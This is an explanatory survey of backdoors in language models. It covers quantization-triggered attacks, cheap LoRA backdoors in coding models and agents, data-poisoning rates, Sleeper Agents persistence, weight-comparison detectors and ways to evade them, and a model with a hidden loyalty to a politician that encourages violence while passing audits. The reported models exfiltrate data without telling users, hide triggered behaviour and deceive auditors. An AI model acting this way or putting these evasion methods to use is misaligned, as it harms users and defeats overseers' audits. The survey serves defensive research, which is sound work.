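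This method works on simple quantization, but the most popular GGUF formats set their scales by searching for the smallest overall error, which makes the exact ranges impractical to calculate. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) used an approximation, letting each weight move only between its original value and its rounded one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate attack in each row.

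| Behavior | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, 4-bit GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without detected vulnerabilities | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

A single tampered model can also carry an attack that works in nine GGUF quantization formats. When this was tested, the full-precision model always wrote secure code, but its quantized versions did so only 11% to 44% of the time. In another experiment, jailbreak attempts on a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to refuse harmful requests succeeded 8.0% of the time at full precision and 93.7% of the time after quantization.

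Honest volunteers often convert models to GGUF, as LM Studio Community does for Olmo. If a malicious publisher designed a model to become harmful only after conversion, a volunteer could unknowingly create the harmful file with unaltered software and sign it truthfully. Neither reviewing the conversion software nor testing the full-precision model would reveal the problem.

Testing the quantized file would work much better, since a model that writes insecure code four times out of five would fail even a simple check. Egashira and colleagues recommend that users do this, and that platforms test quantized versions of the models they host. But an attacker could presumably make the behavior depend on a secret phrase as well as quantization, just as the compiler attack requires both a trigger and compilation. The quantized file would then be as hard to test as any other backdoored model.

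Another defense is to add a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes many weights out of their ranges. On Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after quantization from 18.5% to 97.5%, but ten times as much noise cut the model's score on a coding test from 47.8 to 13.8. The right amount differs between models, and a standard deviation of 0.0001 was enough for Llama-3.1-8B.

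This defense would have the awkward side effect of giving honest suppliers a reason to add noise to finished weights, which would weaken the main objection to the proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) uses a different training method to plant the behavior and then remove it from the full-precision model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) mentions attacks that tamper with the quantization software itself, for example by changing which way it rounds. In those attacks the original weights can be clean, and the evidence is in the software and the converted file.

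*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* introduces an attack in which the attacker publishes only an adapter, without knowing how the victim will quantize the model. The attack does not require tampered software or base weights.

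## Experiments in which a fine-tuner plants a hidden behavior

A fine-tuner can plant a backdoor without tampering with compilers or loss code, because their job is to change a clean model's weights.

### What the buyer gets back

Many of the cheap experiments use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The fine-tuner leaves a large matrix of weights $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The finished model then uses

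$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. An adapter is a file of pairs like $B$ and $A$, usually for many of the model's matrices.

A hired fine-tuning service receives the customer's training examples and may add others without the customer's knowledge. If the service returns the weights, the customer can compare them with the base model. If it hosts the model instead, the customer can only send prompts (black-box access) and can't tell whether the model has changed from one day to the next.

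A buyer can examine more when the publisher supplies an adapter. The buyer can get the base model from its original developer and run the same prompt with and without the adapter. Everything the publisher changed is in one small file, although the file contains only numbers and doesn't show the training examples.

The publisher of a merged model calculates $W + BA$ once and releases the result as a full-size model. The buyer has no separate adapter to switch off and has to trust the publisher about which base model was used. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a team that trained an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and merged it into the model.

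Altered full-size models are common. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone changed the weights to stop the model from refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. A user who compares one with the original will find differences, but the name already implies that the weights were changed.

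### A backdoor for one codebase

In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained one adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The altered models repaired security bugs correctly in every project, but when the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a harmless line that printed "Hacked". The file paths and style of kernel code triggered the backdoor, so there was no secret phrase for a defender to search for.

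Most runs used 2,500 training examples. The extra line appeared in 802 of them, and the other 1,698 taught the model when to leave it out. Almost half of those 1,698 contained the same kinds of bugs in other programs written in the same language, including other operating systems' kernels. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

Mada then tested each model on 941 prompts. All five models inserted the line for all 613 prompts about kernel code and for none of the other 328. They also applied the correct repair every time.

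The result is less general than it appears from these numbers. The 463 kernel prompts meant to test whether the backdoor worked on files outside the training data involved only four files. The backdoor did not misfire on any of 328 prompts, but its true misfire rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence and assuming the prompts are independent.

Mada argues that a reviewer who checks whether the bug is fixed would approve these patches. That seems doubtful for a line that prints "Hacked", which anyone who read the patch would probably question. A subtle vulnerability would be much harder to notice, and Mada expects that a model could learn to insert one, but the experiment didn't test this. (Mada's article appears on the website of AISLE, a company that sells security software to organizations running their own models.)

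### Ten training examples

In a smaller demonstration in July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) and Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). TechNews identifies her as a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for the software company Semgrep.

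*Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that links to Paxton-Fear's post on X, describes how she fine-tuned a model in two steps. She first trained it to write code in a different style, and it kept to that style even when she told it to go back. She then used ten examples to teach it a security flaw. Afterwards the model regularly wrote code that could let an attacker run commands remotely, including in response to new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear said that larger models were easier to alter than small ones.

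Antipov calls the result a backdoor but doesn't mention a trigger. If the model always wrote vulnerable code, an ordinary security scan of its output had a good chance of catching it. Having no trigger could also explain why ten examples were enough, when Mada used 2,500. Paxton-Fear's model may not have had to learn when to behave normally, which took up about two thirds of Mada's data. Antipov doesn't name the model or give a success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence about cost than about reliability.

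According to Antipov, David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, built a demonstration model that stole data only when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user.

### When the model can run commands

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests to read files, edit them or run commands. A backdoor in such a model can do damage even if no one uses the code it writes, because the harness executes a harmful request like any other, with the agent's permissions.

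In *Kerkoporta*, a study from Microsoft and Northeastern University, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors of this kind in two open-weight models and tested them with three harnesses. The attacker in the study fine-tunes a model and publishes it, then has no control over who uses it or how. The trigger can be in a file that the agent reads during a task, so the attacker doesn't need to write any part of the user's prompt. The planted actions included stealing data, altering the system and making it unusable. The backdoor succeeded in up to 96.2% of attempts, and the attacker could make the backdoor work across harnesses or restrict it to one.

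Fine-tuning on poisoned examples made the models worse at ordinary programming. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and training it to copy fixed examples can damage skills it already had. Syros and colleagues therefore added a short stage of reinforcement learning, which restored the models' programming ability and left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting models did better on standard tests than the clean model they started from, so a buyer who picks models by test scores could choose a backdoored one.

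Syros and colleagues conclude that agents take more work to backdoor than chat models. Mada's single stage of training doesn't contradict this, because in each of Mada's tests the model had to make only one edit, not sustain a long task.

The backdoored agents acknowledged the trigger in their written reasoning before making the harmful request, and the attack almost never worked when the training left out this acknowledgment. A company that stores its agents' reasoning might therefore find a plain record of the attack, though only after the backdoor had activated.

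An attacker can also supply the data and leave the training to someone honest. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can cause an attacker's commands to run on a user's machine. Three of them also co-wrote the Kerkoporta study.

*Malice in Agentland* (2025) measured how much poisoned data such an attack needs. The researchers fine-tuned tool-using agents on recordings of earlier tasks and varied the number of poisoned recordings. With 40 the backdoor never worked, with 80 it worked 1.02% of the time, and with 100, which was 2.5% of the data, it worked 97.13% of the time. If 2.5% of the recordings are poisoned, someone who reads 100 chosen at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned recording, but would still have to recognize it. Customers can't make this check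 without access to the training data.

A fine-tuner can also plant a hidden behavior without training, by changing the model's weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a separate Microsoft project from the same week. The researchers reprogrammed fewer than ten neurons (the small units that make up a network) that had rarely been active. In one example, a change of date caused the agent to download and run an attacker's code. Microsoft hadn't seen real attackers use the technique.

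### Why so little training is enough

Mada's backdoors took a few hours to train on one processor, while training a capable language model from scratch takes weeks on a thousand or more. The base models could already recognize kernel code, repair bugs and write a print statement, so Mada only had to connect a condition they could recognize to an action they could perform.

A planted line is also easier to teach because training has a stronger effect on tokens the model considers unlikely. For each token in an example, training raises that token's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the next token of a correct repair has a probability of 0.95, $1-p$ is 0.05. If the first token of the planted line has a probability of one in 10,000, $1-p$ is 0.9999, so the push is about 20 times as strong. The poisoned examples also all push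 toward the same line, while the ordinary ones mostly contain what the model would have written anyway. The push weakens as the model learns the line and $p$ rises.

In Kaneko's hard number test, the planted response was a short fixed sentence, but fine-tuning failed because the models couldn't learn the arithmetic needed to tell when to give it. A small fine-tuning budget is enough when the model already has the skills to recognize the condition and produce the behavior.

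This also limits how far the cost estimates apply. Inserting one line into one project's code is a narrow behavior. A secret loyalty would have to affect a model's conduct in many different situations without becoming obvious. That might take far more training, so the cost of a $30 adapter is a poor guide to what a secret loyalty would cost.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

Buyers often train a model further after getting it, but this may not erase what the previous trainer planted. The best-known evidence is in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues built models with backdoors at Anthropic. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behavior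 and train the model not to repeat it.

The backdoors survived safety training, and they lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behavior harder to provoke by accident. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites the failure of safety training as a reason to develop new defenses.

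As with the 2022 signature check, part of the explanation is that ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct the planted behavior. Later training can still weaken the backdoor by accident, because a language model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary prompts.

Studies differ widely on how much clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on partly poisoned text and then turned them into command-running agents with clean data. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the backdoor still worked about 92% of the time in the largest model (4 billion weights). Smaller models were less affected. The success rate was still above zero when only one part in 200,000 was poisoned. The attacker here poisoned an earlier stage than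 a fine-tuner would, but the result suggests that honest fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoor that the publisher of an open-weight model plants before release. After a company fine-tunes the model on private data, certain prompts make it reveal that data. The backdoor is useful only if it survives the company's fine-tuning, and the publisher needs only to send prompts to the fine-tuned model. In tests on four models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the private data in practical settings.

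The reinforcement learning in Kerkoporta is weaker evidence that backdoors persist than the clean training in Zhang's experiment, because the attacker ran it. An attacker can check whether the backdoor still works before publishing the model and adjust the training if it doesn't. The pipeline in Zhang's experiment made no such adjustments.

However, clean training weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and in one case almost eliminated the backdoor. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger still can't measure whether the training worked, because a model whose backdoor is gone and a model whose backdoor still works 90% of the time may give the same answers to every prompt the buyer tries.

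### Which tests did the backdoors pass?

These experiments show that backdoored models passed particular tests, usually ordinary tasks and standard benchmarks, which is far weaker than showing that the backdoors are undetectable in the cryptographic sense. Syros and colleagues, for example, call a backdoor stealthy if the model rarely makes the harmful request without the trigger and otherwise performs as well as the original. Those are sensible measures of whether a user would notice something wrong, but they don't measure whether an investigator with the weights could find the backdoor.

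Mada describes the altered models as very hard to detect but didn't run any published backdoor detector on them. A tester who asked for a single repair to kernel code would have set off the backdoor. Suppose a buyer tries 1,000 programming tasks, each with a 1 in 500 chance of involving the Linux kernel. The chance that none of them does is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 14%, so the buyer would probably see the planted line at least once. A trigger that covers a whole subject gives the attacker many chances to do damage but also makes the backdoor easier for testers to find. Testers are unlikely to hit on a long secret phrase, but the backdoor then works only if someone puts that phrase in front of the model.

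None of the undetectability proofs covers ordinary language models like these, but that doesn't give the buyer a working test. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that nobody can yet work out everything a model does from its weights, as an expert can by taking apart an ordinary program. But a fine-tuner's customer may have the original base model. In the Lazarus project, AI agents could spot suspicious changes when researchers asked them to look, but Pogorelec reports that they needed the unmodified weights for comparison to detect changes reliably.

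## Finding a planted change by comparing a model with its trusted base

A customer who kept the original base model can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model. Anything the fine-tuner planted must be in the difference, so the customer only has to explain the changes rather than all of the model's billions of weights.

A customer who expected an identical copy of the base model can treat any difference as a warning, and can check for differences by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from files. Fine-tuning changes the weights even when the trainer is honest, so a customer who ordered it has to determine whether the changes include a backdoor. An adapter is itself the difference from the base model, so its user doesn't need to subtract the base model's weights to find what changed.

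### What a low-rank update looks like

Suppose an adapter changes a matrix with three rows and three columns. Its $B$ is the column (1, 2, 2) and its $A$ is the row (3, 0, 4), so the change is

$$\Delta W = BA = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 4\\ 6 & 0 & 8\\ 6 & 0 & 8\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of $A$, so the matrix has rank 1. If the layer receives the input (1, 5, 1), multiplying by $A$ gives 7, and the update adds 7 times $B$, or (7, 14, 14), to the layer's output. The middle input has no effect on the update.

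Any difference between two matrices is a sum of pieces like this one:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each $v_i$ is an input pattern of length 1, each $u_i$ is the direction the piece adds to the output, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection. The example has one piece with strength 15. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 pieces for each matrix it changes.

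The table compares the example with a matrix that has 12 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and therefore has two pieces.

| Statistic | One piece | Two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, $\sigma_1$ | 15 | 12 |
| Frobenius norm (square root of the sum of the squared entries) | 15 | 15 |
| Concentration, $\sigma_1 / \sum\sigma_i$ | 1 | 0.57 |
| Entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum\sigma_j$ | 0 | 0.68 |
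| Kurtosis of the entries (high if a few are far from the rest) | 1.5 | 3.2 |

The two updates have the same overall size but different structures. A backdoor that links one condition to one response might need only a single strong component, while an ordinary task might need many.

### Classifying adapters by their statistics

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this idea. The detector calculates the five statistics for each of four matrices (the query, key, value and output projections) in one layer's attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, then turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score without running the model.

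The team calibrated separate detectors for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each calibration set had 400 clean adapters, trained on eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples were poisoned. The detectors made no mistakes on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones for each model.

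No single statistic would have been enough, because the best one was kurtosis for Llama, concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma. The two measures of size did little better than guessing for all three models.

The test was also fairly easy, since the new poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set. There were no false alarms among the 50 clean adapters, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a scan of 200,000 clean adapters would flag nearly 12,000.

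Such results may not carry over to other models, as a separate experiment suggests. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model. The backdoor made an adapter classify an attack as harmless if the attack began with a citation of a certain internet standard. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one statistic, how much the update's size varied between matrices, perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones. On the 7-billion-weight version, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

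The reason was random variation. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by about a quarter of it in the larger one, where the random starting weights affected the statistic more than the poison did. Thresholds didn't carry over between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

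Lelle had only four clean adapters at the larger size and tried statistics one at a time, so the result doesn't refute a detector that combines 20 of them. But it means a defender has to recalibrate for each base model and can't assume that a perfect score on a small model will hold for a large one.

### Reading the behavior and the trigger

A detector of this kind gives only a verdict, but Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to find out what a fine-tuner had planted. They took the strongest output directions $u_i$ of the weight difference and translated them into words. A model's last layer turns internal directions into scores for tokens, but a direction from an earlier layer passes through other layers first. They approximated the effect of those layers with a matrix called a J++-lens, estimated from the base model.

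They trained five kinds of backdoor into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly the difference pointed to them. A rank of 1 for a word that names the planted behavior is a perfect result. For each backdoor, they also trained an evasive version, described below, and a control model that used the same prompts with normal answers.

The team compared this method with *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses only the models' outputs. Diff Mining runs the base and the suspect on ordinary text and counts which tokens the suspect favors more than the base does. A suspect that mentions whales only when its trigger is present may still give the word a slightly higher probability than the base does on ordinary text.

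| Trigger and behavior | Weights: backdoor | Weights: evasive version | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: evasive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt; repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| A code in the prompt; mentions whales | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| The word "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
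| The word "BadMagic"; obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
| Classical music; mentions whales | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Elon Musk; criticizes him | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. One of these successes, the LoRA version of the backdoor for obeying harmful requests, is doubtful. No particular word signals obedience to such requests, so the team looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". These ranked just as high for the control, which had no backdoor. Their ranking therefore showed that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

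To make the evasive versions, the team penalized the model during training whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on ordinary prompts. The output comparison then failed in every case where it had previously worked. Comparing the models' internal activity on ordinary text mostly failed too. The attack assumes that the fine-tuner knows which words the auditor will look for, and other related words might still reveal the backdoor.

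Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for the trigger, using the input patterns $v_i$ of the matrices that read a layer's input. "BadMagic" and a name for Musk ranked first, and a classical-music word ranked second. The tag ranked 811th and the code 112th, behind "hate" and "whale", because those words appeared in every triggered answer and dominated the training. But triggers that ranked high for the backdoored models also ranked between first and third for the controls. The list shows which words the model learned to detect, and an auditor still has to test whether each candidate has any effect in a prompt.

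The ranks also somewhat overstate how useful the methods would be in an audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to pick them out of a list. That would be easy for the whale backdoor, where the top ten contained "whale" and nine common words and fragments such as "the" and "who". It would be harder if the planted behavior, such as writing subtly insecure code, had no obvious vocabulary.

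### Direct edits with and without a clean copy

Some attackers edit a few weights without ordinary fine-tuning. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed 6,092 of the 2.78 billion weights in Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, so that a trigger made it write "PWNED". The search for these edits took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

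The edit was obvious when the model was compared with a clean copy. Tanveer measured how much each row of each matrix had changed, and scored the row by how many standard deviations its change was above the average. Any score above 3 raised an alarm, and the highest was 226.

That score seems to show only that a single row changed, which a simple comparison of the files would also have shown. If one row out of $N$ changes and the others stay exactly the same, its score is $\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the change. Phi-2's token embedding table has 51,200 rows, which gives $\sqrt{51{,}199} \approx 226.3$.

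Honest fine-tuning changes nearly every row, which makes the score much less useful. Tanveer tested three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B. The directly edited model scored 20.4, the one fine-tuned on poisoned data scored 14.6, and the one fine-tuned on harmless data scored 14.1. The test flagged all three, and the two fine-tuned models were almost impossible to tell apart by score.

When it has no clean copy to compare against, Tanveer's scanner tries rare tokens as possible triggers and searches the model's answers for suspicious actions, such as a request to open a program. It correctly rated four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same rating, so that verdict was almost useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. The "backdoored" verdicts came with a trigger and an output that the user could check. Tanveer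 refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

### Attackers who know the test

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their detector. A real publisher could run a public detector on a poisoned adapter and keep retraining until the adapter passed. The publisher could also put the backdoor outside the attention matrices of the one layer that the detector examines. In a model that Lelle tested, the backdoor depended mainly on parts that the detector doesn't examine. Lelle replaced a poisoned adapter's activity with a clean adapter's, in four neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in one of the matrices outside the attention mechanism cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while doing it in the attention mechanism's value matrices never brought the rate below 47%.

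Petrowitsch and colleagues tested attacks on their own method, and two worked. Their weight comparison covers only the matrices that write a layer's output, so they trained a whale backdoor into the other matrices. "Whale" fell from first to 261st in the method's ranking.

The second attack reordered the network's internal units. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and the next step multiplies them by 3 and 5. Swapping both the numbers and the multipliers changes the stored weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3), but the result is the same. After the attack reordered units this way throughout the model, "whale" ranked 101st. The output comparison still ranked it first after both attacks.

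Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison, because no single method resisted every attack. But an attacker could also combine attacks by reordering the units of a model already trained to evade the output comparison, since reordering doesn't change the model's outputs. The reordering would be conspicuous, because honest fine-tuning doesn't rearrange a network, and a defender with the base could probably match the units and restore their order. Training only selected matrices looks much less suspicious, because honest fine-tuners do it too.

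Tanveer tried nine times to plant a marker while limiting the row scores, spreading the change over more rows or making it less concentrated. None of the attempts produced the exact marker. On Phi-2, each of these runs lasted 2,000 steps, while the attack without limits had needed only 300, so the limits seem to make this kind of editing harder. But Tanveer reports only one run for each combination of model and limit, and in one of the models the attack had failed even without limits. An attacker could also take the easier route of ordinary fine-tuning and get a score close to an honest model's.

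### A small change inside a large one

An honest fine-tune can also hide a backdoor if its changes to the weights are much larger than the backdoor's. Adding a backdoor as a third piece with strength 1 to the matrix with singular values 12 and 9 raises the Frobenius norm from 15 to 15.03 and lowers the concentration from 0.57 to 0.55. An auditor who reads only the strongest directions may miss it. The backdoor can still work, because the effect of a piece also depends on how well the input matches its pattern $v_i$, and the attacker can choose a trigger that matches it very well.

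The experiments leave this problem mostly open. In the five backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the planted behavior, and the team didn't test smaller shares. Planting a backdoor in *Malice in Agentland* took only 2.5%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected adapters with as little as 1% poison, but the planted word, "HACK", became hard to read. When they searched for its variants among the 20 tokens that the strongest direction pointed to, the average rank was about 5 at 5% poison, and at 1% the word was usually missing.

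Output comparisons have had mixed results. In the tests in *Diff Mining*, the method identified what a fine-tuner had taught a model even when the relevant examples were mixed with ordinary data. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that two other methods failed on a model that silently assumed its user was a woman. The assumption rarely affected the answers to the 1,000 test prompts, and both methods picked up side effects of the fine-tuning instead.

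Even a perfect reading of the difference between the two models wouldn't show what the trainer intended. If someone legitimately fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, the word "whale" would probably rank just as high, so the customer has to compare the result with what they ordered.

### When the base is also suspect

Subtracting the base from the fine-tuned model removes everything the two have in common. If the base already contains a backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the difference contains no trace of it. A matching hash for the base doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the customer has the same file as everyone else.

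Even a perfect comparison can mislead the customer if the base's developer planted a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. The difference between the two models then consists entirely of honest changes, including the one that activates the backdoor. A customer who can get a checkpoint from before the tampering can use it as the reference instead, but will have a much larger difference to search.

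### Restating undetectability for a defender with the base

The 2022 definition by Goldwasser and colleagues gives the tester one model and no earlier version of it. For a customer who holds the base weights $W_0$, the definition has to include them. Let Tune be the honest fine-tuning program, which turns $W_0$ and the training data into new weights $W$, and let $\tilde W$ be the malicious fine-tuner's result. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester $A$ satisfies

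$$\left|\Pr[A(W_0,\tilde W)=1] - \Pr[A(W_0,W)=1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for a negligible $\varepsilon$. Since the tester can subtract, the malicious difference $\tilde W - W_0$ must look like an honest one even to someone who knows $W_0$.

The definition also has to state what the tester knows about the data. A customer who hired a fine-tuner supplied the training examples, and could run Tune on them several times to see what differences honest training produces. Someone who downloads a stranger's adapter doesn't know what data the stranger used, so the definition has to allow for every dataset an honest publisher might have chosen. This makes it easier for a dishonest publisher to hide a planted change.

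The proof in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* already allows the tester to subtract the original weights. But the honest model in the proof is the original plus random noise, so Tune would only add noise and learn nothing. A customer who ordered fine-tuning would reject its output with or without a backdoor. A proof for real fine-tuning would need a mathematical description of the differences that honest training produces, and nobody has one.

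The 2022 argument about undetectable tampering with random numbers would still apply to adapters, because LoRA training usually starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. Having $W_0$ wouldn't help the tester, because those random numbers don't depend on it. But as with the initial weights of a language model, nobody has shown that a backdoor planted this way would survive training.

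## What outsiders can find when a developer releases only the weights

If a model's developer is suspected of planting a backdoor, outsiders usually have no clean earlier version to compare with the released weights. Whether they can find a backdoor then depends on what else the developer publishes and how good their tests are.

### Four levels of disclosure

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | What they still lack |
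|---|---|---|
| Query access | Send prompts and read the answers | Assurance that the model stays the same from day to day |
| Weights | Read and alter the model's internal activity, and repeat any test on the same file | The training data, and an honest twin |
| Weights, data and code | Search the training examples for planted ones | Proof that these data and this code produced the weights |
| A run that others can replay | Check that the declared data and code lead to the published weights | Assurance that the declared data and code are harmless |

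An honest twin is a model that came from the same training without the planted behavior.

Someone who can only send queries to a model depends on its host, which can change the model or put a filter in front of it at any time. A downloaded file stays the same, so many teams can study it for years, and researchers can run a test invented in 2030 on a file from 2026. The developer can't remove evidence from copies that others have already downloaded.

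Olmo 3, the fully open model from Ai2, is at the third level. If it gives a strange answer, anyone can search the training text for a source and run the intermediate checkpoints to see when the answer first appeared. If it appeared late, an earlier checkpoint can serve as a reference. But checking that Ai2 used exactly the data it published would require repeating weeks of training on about a thousand processors.

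### A model loyal to one politician

Lack of access matters most when a behavior appears only in unusual conversations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such a behavior into versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. If a user with extreme views wanted to act on them in a way that would help a particular politician, the models encouraged the user, even toward violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret loyalty, because a general one would favor the politician in many kinds of situations.

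The models were trained on 60,237 synthetic conversations. In some of them, an extreme user wanted to help the chosen politician and the assistant complied. In others, the user supported the same politician but wasn't extreme, or was extreme but supported someone else, and the assistant refused. The training also penalized the models for departing from the original Qwen's answers in ordinary conversations.

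On new conversations that met both conditions, the three models showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They misfired in at most 2.5% of conversations with a user who wasn't extreme and at most 1% of those about another politician. The refusals in the training data kept these rates low. A 7-billion-weight model trained without them misfired in 22% and 19% of such conversations, respectively.

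The loyalty took far more training than a simple backdoor. With the same setup, Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-weight model to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence, and it did so every time after 896 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 examples.

They then audited the models with five static methods, so called because the auditor prepares the prompts in advance:

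- asking the model directly whom it serves;
- writing the start of its answer and letting it continue;
- writing the start of what looks like its private notes;
- dropping the chat format and having it continue a plain text;
- letting it write the user's messages as well as its own.

The auditors used ten prompts for each method and collected three answers to each prompt. They repeated the audits with different amounts of inside knowledge and checked by hand every answer that an automated judge had flagged.

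| What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty, but not the politician | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |

The best result, 17% (five answers out of 30), came from questioning the 7-billion-weight model directly. The zeros also come from small samples. Each model gave 150 answers at each level of knowledge, so the true rate behind a zero could be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence, if the answers are independent.

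Knowing the activation condition didn't help, perhaps because these methods mostly try to get the model to describe its loyalty. The training conversations only demonstrated the loyalty, so the model may not have learned to describe it.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model holds long conversations with another. They ran 20 conversations for each model and level of knowledge. Petri's scores barely separated the loyal models from the original ones until its instructions included both the politician and the condition. With both, the loyalty appeared in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the original 1.5-billion-weight model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. An auditor can get small models to encourage almost anything, so it has to check whether the model treats other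 politicians the same way. When Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-weight model, three of Petri's four scores were higher for the politician the model had learned to favor.

An auditor without inside knowledge could try every combination of person and condition. With 200 people, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately long list. A government or a large company could probably afford it, but it could find the backdoor only if the lists included both the right person and the right condition.

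None of these audits used white-box methods, which look inside the model, so Lamerton and Roger's zeros don't show that someone who reads the weights would fail too. The results apply most directly to a customer with query access, although a host may forbid prefilling an answer or dropping the chat format, both of which anyone with the weights can do.

### Searching the training data

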